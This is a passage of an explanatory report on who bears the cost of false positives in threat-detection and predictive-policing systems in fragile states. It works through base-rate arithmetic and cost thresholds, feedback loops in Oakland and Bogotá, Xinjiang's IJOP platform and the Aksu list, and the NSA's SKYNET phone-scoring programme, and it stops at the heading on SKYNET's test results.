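# Who bears the cost of false positives in AI threat detection in fragile states

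## What a false positive is, and why rare threats produce so many

A false positive in threat detection is a person, vehicle or building that a system wrongly flags as a threat. Armies, police forces and border agencies use such systems to help decide whom to stop, search, arrest or attack. Some systems compare a face or fingerprint with a list of wanted people. Others use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past examples, to give each person a score based on phone records, movements or earlier arrests. The developer, which builds the system or the model inside it, is often a different organisation from the deployer, which runs the system and acts on its flags. The consequences of a wrong flag depend mostly on the deployer and can range from a ten-minute delay at a checkpoint to a missile strike.

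Where courts and police work reasonably well, someone the police wrongly arrest can usually find a lawyer and get a hearing, and sometimes compensation. In fragile states, whose institutions cope poorly with the risks they face, people wrongly flagged as threats often have no such recourse and bear the harm themselves. How many people this happens to depends on simple arithmetic that even people who work with statistics can get wrong.

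### Four outcomes and two error rates

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless person, and a false negative, or miss, when it fails to flag a real threat.

Suppose 100 people in a region of a million are preparing attacks. The base rate, which is the share of real threats in the population, is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the real threats and flags 1% of the harmless people.

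| | Real threats | Harmless people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 1% is the false positive rate, the share of harmless people that the system flags. An officer looking at a flag needs to know the share of flags that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. Here it is 9,999 out of 10,089, or 99%. A salesman can truthfully quote the 1%, but a commander who takes it to mean that 99 flags in 100 are right is mistaken, because only about 1 in 100 is.

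The general formula needs three quantities. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of real threats detected and f for the false positive rate. Then:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d·b]

When b is tiny, harmless people outnumber threats by so much that even a small f produces more false flags than correct ones. If the same detector scanned a population in which 1 person in 100 was a threat, 52% of its flags would be wrong. At 1 in 10, the share would fall to 9%. A trial on a sample full of known militants is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform in a city. For even half the flags to be right at the original base rate, the false positive rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless person in 11,000.

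Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is also a poor guide when threats are rare. The detector in the table is 99% accurate, but one that never flagged anybody would be 99.99% accurate. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, an encyclopedia entry on machine learning, point out that if accuracy is the only goal and one class is very rare, putting everything in the common class is often the right choice. They add that the rare class may also have too few examples for a system to learn from, a problem that reweighting the data does not fix.

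A single false positive rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed among people. Errors are rarely independent, because whatever triggered a flag, such as a job with a lot of travel or a phone number shared with a cousin, is still there the next day. The same people are therefore likely to be stopped repeatedly. If errors were independent, anyone who passed a scanner with a 1% false positive rate every day would instead have an even chance of being wrongly flagged within 69 days. Error rates can also differ a good deal between communities.

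### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which the system flags someone. A lower threshold catches more threats and more harmless people; a higher one spares the harmless and lets more threats through. A better detector can reduce both errors at once. Moving the threshold can only exchange one for the other. Suppose that the detector above could run at three settings (the figures are invented, but the shape is typical):

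| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 99.8% |

Going from the high setting to the middle one adds about 225 wrong flags for each extra threat caught. Going from the middle setting to the low one adds more than 4,400 for each extra threat, because the last few threats look the most like everybody else.

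Is that price worth paying? The standard answer comes from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist then at the University of California, San Diego. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that one should choose whichever action has the lowest expected cost, where a cost may be lost time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Let p be the probability that a given person is a threat, C_FP the cost of a wrong flag and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the person alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

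(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, flagging someone is the better choice only when they are more likely than not to be a threat. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong flag, that threshold falls to a probability of 1%. Both thresholds assume that correct decisions do no harm. This is less restrictive than it looks, because Ling and Sheng show that subtracting the harm of a correct decision from the harm of the corresponding mistake never changes the resulting decision.

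It can thus be rational to act on something that is probably not true. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng use an airport, where missing a passenger with a bomb costs far more than searching an innocent one. In both cases the wrong flag is cheap, and that is doing most of the work. In the worked example a flagged person is a threat with a probability of 0.9% on average, so acting on every flag pays only if a miss is at least 111 times as costly as a wrong flag. For a bag search that condition is easy to meet. If the response is an air strike on a house, C_FP is the lives of the people inside, and each missed threat would have to cost more than a hundred times as many. (The average conceals some variation, of course: the people with the highest scores are likelier to be threats than those just over the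 line.)

Deployers often say that human review, in which a person checks each flag before anyone acts on it, solves this problem. In principle, review allows a low threshold for opening a file and a much higher one for an arrest or a strike. It helps to the extent that the reviewer has time and has information the system lacked. At twenty minutes each, the 10,089 flags in the example would take one analyst 84 forty-hour weeks.

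The rule also needs a real probability, and a score between 0 and 1 may not be one. Developers commonly train a detector on a sample with a far higher share of threats than the population, because otherwise the sample would contain hardly any. A deployer that takes the resulting scores at face value can greatly overestimate the chance that a person is a threat. Elkan shows how to correct the scores, assuming that only the base rate differs between the sample and the population. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless people gives someone a probability of 0.9. If 1 person in 10,000 in the population is a threat, the corrected probability is about 1 in 1,100.

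Misjudging the base rate does the same damage as misjudging costs. Ling and Sheng note that when a developer adjusts a detector by changing the mix of its training examples, doubling the assumed share of threats has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss or halving the cost of a wrong flag. An agency that overestimates the share of insurgents in a district will therefore treat the people there as though wrong flags mattered less, even if its values haven't changed. The formula also doesn't specify whose costs to include, and a deployer that bears only part of C_FP will set a lower threshold.

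### Wrong matches and wrong lists

Many systems look for people on a watchlist instead of scoring everyone. The watchlist contains people the deployer wants to find and then stop, question, arrest or target. These systems can flag a harmless person in two different ways.

A false match occurs when the system mistakes one person for someone on the list because they share a name or have similar faces. A wrongful listing occurs when the system correctly matches someone who should never have been on the list. For example, an informer may have had a grudge, a clerk may have copied the wrong line, or an officer may have assumed that someone who attended a funeral belonged to an armed group.

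Better technology reduces only false matches. It makes things worse for someone who is on the list by mistake, because a sharper camera will recognise them at every gate. A laboratory can estimate how often a system confuses two people by running it on photographs of known individuals, but it cannot measure how many people are listed by mistake. That would require examining the grounds for each entry, which deployers tend to keep secret. A test that counts only matching errors will score the arrest of a wrongly listed person as a success.

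The two errors also need different remedies. Someone caught by a false match has to prove who they are. This is hard in places with higher fragility, where, according to the OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025), a large share of the population has no identity papers or birth certificate. Proving identity doesn't help someone who was wrongly listed, because it only confirms the match. They need somebody with authority over the list to reopen the decision.

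Whether a listing is a false positive should depend on whether the person in fact posed a threat, even when a government lists its critics on purpose. That case is awkward because the government doesn't consider the listing a mistake. But if the deployer's wishes defined what a threat is, no listing could ever be an error.

### Why the errors go unrecorded

Calculating the share of flags that are wrong requires finding out whether the people flagged were threats. Calculating the false positive rate also requires a count of the harmless people the system scanned and did not flag. Deployers in a conflict seldom collect either kind of data.

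Suppose that the deployer in the worked example re-examines 200 of its 10,089 flags because relatives complained, and clears 198 people. If it counts every unexamined flag as correct, it can report an error rate of 2%, when the true rate is 99%. The error rate among the re-examined files was also 99%, but they were a small and unrepresentative group, and an official could easily dismiss them as exceptions.

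Missed threats are usually easier to notice than false positives. When a bomb goes off, everyone knows the detector failed. A farmer's wrongful detention is recorded as an error only if somebody investigates, and if the response to the flag was lethal, the person with the strongest reason to complain is dead. An agency that hears about its misses but never about its wrong flags will probably lower its threshold for flagging over the years, believing that it is learning from experience.

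The records can also mislead the next model trained on them. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *When Early Warning Is Built on Uncertain Data* is a practitioner's account of building warning maps for South Sudan. Places with good reporting networks look more violent in the data, while remote areas hardly appear, so a model trained on such records risks "predicting visibility rather than vulnerability". The facts about an incident may also arrive late or incomplete, or be politically sensitive. The essay offers no measurements and concerns warnings meant to protect civilians, but the same problems should arise in police and army data. They may well be worse there, because officers record the most arrests where they patrol most, and an unreviewed arrest looks like a confirmed threat in the file.

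A low error rate reported by a deployer that does not investigate its flags is therefore weak evidence that its system is accurate. Journalists and human rights groups can't calculate the rate either without a count of all the flags, though the cases they manage to document show that errors happen and how they affect people.

### What counts as a fragile state

The most widely used measure of fragility comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich democracies. The OECD defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little capacity in the state, the wider system or communities to manage or absorb it. It scores countries and territories on 56 indicators in six dimensions: economic, environmental, human, political, security and societal. A combined score of −1.18 or below means high fragility, and −2.7 or below means extreme fragility.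 The OECD sets these cut-offs at natural breaks in the data, so a country near a cut-off can cross it without changing much.

The OECD updates the framework every two years. The latest edition, *States of Fragility 2025* (2025), covers 177 countries and territories and places 61 in the top two bands, 43 with high fragility and 18 with extreme fragility. About 2.1 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, live in those 61. The edition also drops "fragile context" as a general label, on the grounds that every country sits somewhere on a spectrum of fragility and that many people find a yes-or-no label insulting. People still use "fragile state" as shorthand for the 61, though not all of them are states.

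Afghanistan, Somalia and Syria fall in the extreme band and Pakistan in the high one. Myanmar is among the 61, as is the West Bank and Gaza Strip, which the OECD treats as a single territory. Most of the data date from 2023, so the scores do not reflect the later course of the war in Gaza or the fall of the Syrian government at the end of 2024. Whether a flagged person can do anything about an error is the relevant question in Bogotá, Xinjiang and Iran, whatever band the country is in. The OECD warns that national scores can hide local pockets of fragility.

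The OECD calculates that none of the 61 fragile contexts is on track to meet the United Nations development goal for peace, justice and strong institutions. This may be the most telling result for someone trying to contest a flag.

People in these places also suffer the attacks that a detector misses. In 2023 organised violence affected 27 of these 61 places. The OECD estimates that in 2024 about 14% of people living in places with high or extreme fragility were directly exposed to it, and about 55% in Myanmar. These figures cover battles, explosions and violence against civilians by any side, including the armies that run detectors, so they do not measure misses, but they do show that the harm counted in C_FN is real. Raising every threshold would make a shopkeeper in Mogadishu less likely to lose a son to a wrong arrest, but more likely to lose him to a car bomb that nobody stopped.

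### Who runs the systems, and who can hold them to account

A fragile state may deploy the system itself, as when its police screen travellers on its own roads. The people flagged are then its own citizens, who should in principle be able to correct it through elections, courts and newspapers. But according to the OECD, 34 regimes in places with high or extreme fragility became more autocratic between 2019 and 2023, while 14 became more democratic, with losses in the conduct of elections, press freedom and the room for civil society.

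A foreign military acting inside a fragile state may answer to a strong parliament and a free press at home. But a family in the district where its drones fly cannot vote in that country and often has no realistic way to bring a case in its courts.

A warring or occupying power screens a population that it is fighting or controls by force. It can be responsive to its own citizens and still face few consequences for errors about the other side's citizens. The laws of war protect civilians in such a conflict, but they are hard to enforce while the fighting lasts.

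Finally, a foreign donor government or an international agency may pay for a state's fingerprint database or border software, which local officials then run. When something goes wrong, the donor and the officials can each blame the other. The equipment also tends to stay in place when the government changes, so it may end up in the hands of a government the donor would never have chosen to supply.

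Each of these deployers may face or escape three kinds of accountability. It is exposed to questions if a court, legislature, auditor or journalist can make it explain what it did and produce its records. It is exposed to penalties if somebody can punish it for errors, by dismissing or prosecuting officials, cutting its budget or voting its leaders out. It is exposed to claims if the people it wrongly flagged can demand something from it. All three are weaker when several organisations are involved. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative observes that responsibility for a false alarm or a miss by a humanitarian model is often spread so thinly across data collection, modelling and decision-making that nobody holds it.

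One part can also occur without the others. A parliamentary committee may question generals for a day without any of them losing a post. An army may pay a dead man's family without admitting error or taking his brother off the list. A remedy is what the wrongly flagged person gets afterwards, such as release, removal from a list, an apology or payment, and it depends mostly on claims. Questions and penalties may improve the next decision without giving that person anything.

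## Predictive policing in Bogotá and Xinjiang

Predictive policing uses past records to decide where police should patrol or whom they should watch. A system that forecasts places divides a city into a grid, estimates how much crime each cell will have the next day and flags the cells with the highest estimates, known as hot spots, for extra patrols. A system that scores people produces a list of names. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him against committing any more crimes, though he hadn't committed any. As Lum and Isaac (2016) recount in *To predict and serve?*, McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", which used arrests and locations to forecast who might become involved in violence.

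Researchers have built crime forecasts that flag places in Bogotá, Colombia, while a police platform in Xinjiang, in north-west China, flags people. Both kinds of system depend on records that the police help to create. A person who is wrongly flagged suffers most of the harm but at least has a specific flag to contest. If police wrongly flag a square kilometre, everyone there may face more stops and searches, and nobody can ask to come off the list because it contains no names.

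### How patrols produce the records that confirm a forecast

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police spend 90% of their patrol days in one of them. Officers record what they see, so about 90% of the incidents they discover come from that neighbourhood. A model trained on those records forecasts nine times as much crime there as in the other. The department again sends 90% of its patrols there, so the new records match the forecast and make it look accurate.

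Lum and Isaac showed how this could happen using police records from Oakland, California. Police there had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, and found that it was spread much more evenly than arrests. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the arrest records for each day of 2011. It would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. A second simulation assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When these extra records were fed back into the algorithm, the gap between its forecasts for flagged areas and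 other areas kept growing.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a more general result. In their model, an urn holds red balls for recorded incidents in neighbourhood A and black balls for those in neighbourhood B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the department never learns that the rates are equal. When the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, the department eventually sends the officer only to B, although B has just 52% of the crime.

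Crimes that residents report weaken this effect, because those records don't depend on where the officer went, but they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for it by discarding some of the incidents that officers discover. If patrols spend 90% of their days in A, the department should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and only 10% of those in B. In simulations this brought the forecasts close to the true rates, and a police force could do it without changing the vendor's software. The correction assumes that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to how much there is.

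PredPol has answered Lum and Isaac's argument for this loop by saying that its forecasts use neither drug offences nor arrests, and The Markup (2021), a news outlet, noted that their study did not involve forecasts that police had received. A more serious objection comes from a trial in Pittsburgh, where officers made 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols of forecast hot spots, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Patrols that deter crime and lead to almost no arrests add few records of their own. Pittsburgh may not be typical, since a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that forecasts reduced crime. The loop is probably strongest for offences that police find by looking for them, such as possessing drugs or lacking papers, and in forces that reward officers for arrests.

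*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses data from Baltimore, raises the possibility that the bias in forecasts could shift over longer runs to disadvantage different neighbourhoods.

### Bogotá: unequal reporting

PredPol's defence was that its data come from victims, not patrols. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether that defence is sufficient. The test required knowing how much crime goes unreported in each part of a city, which cannot be measured from police data alone. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 randomly selected residents across the 19 urban districts, asking whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it to the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who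 had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

Multiplying the two shares gives the number of reports that police would receive. Usaquén had more victims per resident than Kennedy, but Kennedy produced more reports:

| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported it | Reports per 1,000 residents | True crime needed for a flag |
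|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |

The last column shows the average lowest number of expected crimes per cell per day at which a cell still became a hot spot in the simulation. These numbers are low because the researchers scaled the population down to a fortieth to save computing time, so only the differences between districts matter.

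Akpinar and colleagues divided Bogotá into cells of one square kilometre and generated six years of simulated crimes, using a model similar to PredPol's in which each crime temporarily raises the chance of another nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. They adjusted the number of crimes in each district to match the survey, then deleted crimes at random until the share remaining matched the survey's reporting rate. They trained one forecasting model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones, each on about four years of data. On each of the following 189 days, each model flagged the 50 cells with its highest forecasts, about 5.7% of the city. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times.

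The model trained on all crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126.1%, or 3.3 cells too many on an average day. At least about a fifth of the flagged cells in Kennedy were therefore false positives. Because the number of flags was fixed at 50, each false positive displaced a real hot spot. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be flagged. Kennedy had too many patrols, while people in Usaquén went without patrols that local crime levels justified.

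Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district much closer to the truth, but the corrected model often picked the wrong cells. In Usaquén, where the rate is 0.13, the division raises every forecast by the same factor, including forecasts for cells where, by chance, an unusually large share of victims had gone to the police. The corrected model flagged cells there with noticeably less crime than a cell needed to be flagged by the model trained on all crimes. A proper correction would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. A simpler model based on a moving average of past crime had the same problems, so the cause lies in the data rather than in one vendor's algorithm.

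The over-flagged districts in this simulation were middle-class, lower-middle-class and working-class, so the wrong flags did not fall mainly on the poor. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, had the lowest reporting rate, perhaps because it has more burglary and theft than other districts. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a below-average reporting rate. The researchers had no information on victims' race or ethnicity, and they left out any effect of patrols on crime or on people's willingness to report it. The survey recorded where victims lived, not where the crime took place.

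This was a simulation, not an audit of software in use. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) describes building a real forecasting model for the city and gives partial results from the field. It also makes the best case for having one. In the years it cites, 2% of Bogotá's street segments accounted for all of the murders and a quarter of all crimes, but received less than 10% of effective patrol time. The simulation doesn't refute that argument, but it suggests that the one-quarter figure may partly reflect where people are more likely to call the police. The concentration of murders is much harder to explain that way.

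People who distrust the police tend to report fewer crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite a Milwaukee study in which residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A system that uses only victims' reports would therefore flag a community that fears the police too rarely, and one that uses arrests would flag it too often. Most police databases contain both kinds of data, and, as Lum and Isaac say, nobody knows how the two effects balance.

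### Why groups with higher recorded rates get more wrong flags

When a system scores people, differences between groups in recorded offending lead to differences in wrong flags, even if the system is equally reliable for everyone. Let p be the base rate in a group. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flags that are right, which is one minus the share that are wrong. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of real threats that the system misses, and FPR the false positive rate. Then

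FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This follows from the definitions. In a group of N people there are pN real threats, and the system catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying this ratio by the number of threats caught gives the number of harmless people flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N harmless people in the group gives the false positive rate.

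Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have recorded base rates of 10% and 2%. In both groups, half of the flags are right (PPV = 0.5) and the system misses half of the threats (FNR = 0.5).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded threats | 100 | 20 |
| Recorded threats flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless people flagged | 50 | 10 |
| All harmless people | 900 | 980 |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 1.0% |

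The deployer can truthfully claim that half of the flags are right in both groups, but a harmless member of group A is still more than five times as likely to be flagged. To bring A's false positive rate down to B's while keeping half of the flags right, the deployer would have to miss 91% of the threats in A instead of 50%. Alternatively, it could look for better evidence about people in A until about 84% of the flags there were right. As long as the base rates differ, no choice of threshold can equalize the share of flags that are right, the false positive rate and the share of threats missed, unless the detector makes no wrong flags or catches nobody.

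The 10% and the 2% are recorded rates, and patrols may have produced the difference between them. If so, the disparity in wrong flags cannot be defended as the result of a real difference between the groups. Suppose that 100 people in each group are threats, and that police have recorded all of them in A but only a fifth of them in B. The system then misses between 80 and 90 of the 100 threats in B, depending on how many of the ten people who seem to be wrongly flagged there committed offences that were never recorded. It wrongly flags at most 10 of B's 900 harmless people, or 1.1%. Harmless people in A get at least five times as many wrong flags, even though the two groups behave identically.

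The records may also be wrong about A. If half of the 100 people recorded as threats in A were innocent people whom police arrested, and the system flags them as often as it flags the real threats, then 75 of its 100 flags are wrong rather than 50, and the false positive rate is 7.9%. The deployer would not see the additional errors, because it uses the same faulty records to estimate the base rate and to check whether a flag was right.

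Outsiders can sometimes spot odd crime records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to compare areas with similar crime patterns and find places where reporting diverges. It notes that a divergence doesn't show how much crime is missing.

### The platform in Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. From late 2016 the authorities detained up to a million of them, by credible estimates, in what the government calls political education camps. One of the campaign's main tools was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that collects data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, developed the system.

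Most of what outsiders know about how the platform works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019. The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. They rebuilt many of the app's screens and read the source code for others. They had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could see what officials were told to do through the app, but not how the central system flagged people or how often.

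The app sent officials on "investigative missions" to check on people who had used more electricity than normal, driven a car registered to someone else, stayed abroad "too long", or had a phone that dropped off the network. It flagged 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. It also directed officials to watch for people who did not socialise with their neighbours, often avoided using their front door, donated to mosques, or preached without permission. Some instructions concerned terrorism, such as checking phones for violent videos and looking into the families of suicide bombers, but Human Rights Watch concluded that many, perhaps most, of the triggers had no clear connection to terrorism.

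Much of the platform seemed to consist of simple rules, such as one that flagged a person for investigation if they bought petrol for a car registered to someone else. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares the platform with five other systems, also finds that simple rules, not machine-learned predictions, determined detentions, although the cameras that supply the data use advanced image recognition. Such a rule gives no probability and has no threshold to adjust. Anyone who refuels a borrowed car meets the condition, and very few of these people are planning an attack.

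Officials then reviewed the flags. For unusual electricity use, they could choose an innocent explanation from a menu, such as renovation work, new appliances or being a farmer. If the reviewer was not satisfied, the case went to the police. For people the platform flagged at checkpoints, the app listed three possible actions: collect information, hold for questioning, or arrest immediately.

### What the Aksu list showed

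In late 2018 an anonymous source in Xinjiang leaked a spreadsheet entitled "List of IJOP Trainees" (IJOP is the platform's acronym). It named more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom officials had sent to the camps and gave the reason for each detention. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the list. Several checks together make forgery unlikely, though none is conclusive alone. Relatives abroad recognised 18 of the names. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official public blacklist. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of them apparently belonging to Uyghurs from Aksu. Two experts on Xinjiang also thought the file looked authentic.

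One entry concerned a woman Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. The platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number, and Ms. T's sister answered.

Officials detained others for studying the Quran without permission, travelling without telling anyone, repeatedly switching off their phones, or being born after 1980, and so belonging to a generation officials considered untrustworthy. They detained one man for not paying rent on his land. They cited terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of the people on the list, but did not allege that any of them had committed, plotted or supported violence. About four-fifths of this group were on the list because of a relative.

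The list is not enough to determine whether close to 100% of flags were wrong. It covers one part of one prefecture and includes only people whom officials detained after a flag, not those they cleared. Violent suspects may have gone to prison instead of a camp, and the one-sentence entries may omit details. But the entries give the deployer's own grounds for detention, and in the great majority of cases those grounds were lawful, everyday behaviour.

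A rough comparison with government figures suggests the same conclusion. In a March 2019 policy paper, the Chinese government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Even if all of them had been among a million detainees, they would have made up about 1.3%. A million is a high estimate, but with half a million detainees the share would still be only 2.6%. These percentages aren't error rates for the platform, because it did not select everyone in the camps.

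Nearly all of these errors were wrongful listings, not false matches. The platform had identified Ms. T correctly. In one exception, officials detained a person after someone else used that person's lost identity card.

Xinjiang had a loop similar to the one between patrols and records, but it ran through families. The app sent officials to investigate relatives of people the platform was already monitoring or who were newly held for endangering security. Each detention therefore created new suspects. If every detention brought five relatives under suspicion and officials detained one of them, the campaign could continue indefinitely without any other evidence. A man named Nur told Human Rights Watch that his family's identity cards had set off alarms at checkpoints ever since police took him away.

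The entry for one man shows most clearly how the authorities weighed false positives against missed threats. They detained him because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". Under Elkan's rule, a deployer that loses nothing from wrong flags would set its threshold at zero and send anyone whose innocence is not certain to a camp.

Quotas had a similar effect. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that after a time every locality had a quota for arrests, and that "we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. A quota fixes the number of detainees regardless of how many threats there are. The same official said that officials exhausted by the number of checks began to ask leading questions ("you were working the fields?") and to record that everything was fine. This careless review probably spared some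 people whom a diligent officer would have sent to a camp. This is one person's account, but the app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which gives some support to the part about pressure.

China has publicly defended the system as a whole. The authorities say their technology is "sophisticated" and targets terrorists "with precision". According to the Oudtshoorn Courant's *Big data turbocharged repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020), China describes the camps as vocational training centres. Xinjiang has suffered real attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, but the government controls information about violence there so tightly that outsiders can't estimate the base rate. Human Rights Watch wrote to the heads of the contractor and of the subsidiary that built the app, and had received no answer when it published its report. Sania and colleagues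 note that the authorities have never disclosed the results of the platform's pilot.

### Weak capacity and weak oversight

In fragile states, a government that can't do a job well usually can't be held accountable for doing it badly either. Comparing China and Colombia helps to separate these two problems, because China is a strong state with little accountability and Colombia has working courts.

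Xinjiang's errors did not result from a lack of capacity. The authorities collected biometric data from residents aged 12 to 65, linked it to phones, cars and petrol purchases, and sent 200,000 officials to visit people at home. This mainly let them flag more people. Detainees had no lawyer and no trial, and Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or judges approved the detentions, as China's constitution requires for arrests. People had no formal way to find out what data the platform held on them. A week after police released a man named Alim from detention as innocent, he set off an alarm at a shopping mall. Officers told him that the list changed every day and that he had better avoid public places. The authorities faced no questions, penalties or claims at home, and the people they flagged had no remedy.

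In Colombia, outsiders could at least examine what the police were doing. The chamber of commerce published the survey that made the Bogotá simulation possible, and in Medellín researchers could test patrols directly. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) reanalyses a 2015 experiment there that randomly assigned 384 of 967 hot spots, within limits set by the police, to get at least 105 minutes of patrol a day instead of about an hour. A police force that allows such experiments can learn that it is wrong. Still, courts are of limited use against a forecast of where crime will happen. Someone in Kennedy whom police search unlawfully can complain about the search, but is unlikely to know that the officers were there because of a wrong forecast.

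Fragile states often lack both capacity and oversight. Two recent papers help only indirectly, because neither measures how often police in a fragile state act on a wrong flag. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) develops a method for fitting forecasting models when many crimes go unreported. It tests the method on simulated crimes modelled on Bogotá because police usually don't share the real data. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation for Bolivia, reasonably assumes that the chance a victim reports a crime depends on trust in institutions and on witness protection. A reform in the model can therefore raise recorded crime while actual crime stays the same. Even a simulation like the one for Bogotá requires a survey of victims in every district, which is rare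 anywhere and particularly hard to carry out in a city where people are afraid to tell a stranger that they have been robbed.

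## Phone records and suspected couriers in Pakistan: the NSA's SKYNET programme

SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), used machine learning, whereas the police platform in Xinjiang mostly applied fixed rules. SKYNET scored about 55 million phones in Pakistan on how much their users behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. It is one of the few secret threat detectors whose error rates outsiders can see, because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists two sets of slides about it.

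Al-Qaeda's leaders avoided phones and sent messages by hand, so a courier could lead to the people the US most wanted to find. The CIA located Osama bin Laden by using calling patterns to track one of his couriers, according to The Intercept (2015), the American news site that published the SKYNET slides. The NSA wanted to use the handful of couriers it already knew to find more.

### How SKYNET scored a phone

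The programme used metadata, which covers who called whom, when, for how long and from which cell tower, but not what they said. The records came from Pakistan's major phone companies, though the slides do not explain how the NSA got them. The first deck, the NSA's *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (2015), dated June 2012, describes turning each phone's records into 80 features, such as the number of cell towers it connected to and the average number of incoming calls a day. Analysts scored each pairing of a phone number and a SIM card, so somebody with two SIM cards counted twice.

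To combine the features, the analysts used a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the phone connected to more than 30 towers this week and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The software picks the questions that best separate the known couriers from everyone else in the training data. A single tree often reflects accidents in its examples, so the software builds hundreds, each from a random draw of the phones and features, and averages their results. If 300 of 500 trees classify a phone as a courier's, the phone scores 0.6. As with any uncorrected score, this does not mean there is a 60% chance that the user is a courier.

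This model was one part of a larger system. The second deck, The Intercept's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), lists it beside simpler searches, such as one for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month. Other suspicious signs included receiving calls but never making any, often swapping SIM cards or handsets, often switching the phone off, and staying overnight in another town. The deck provides for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and decide which deserved attention.

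### The test and its numbers

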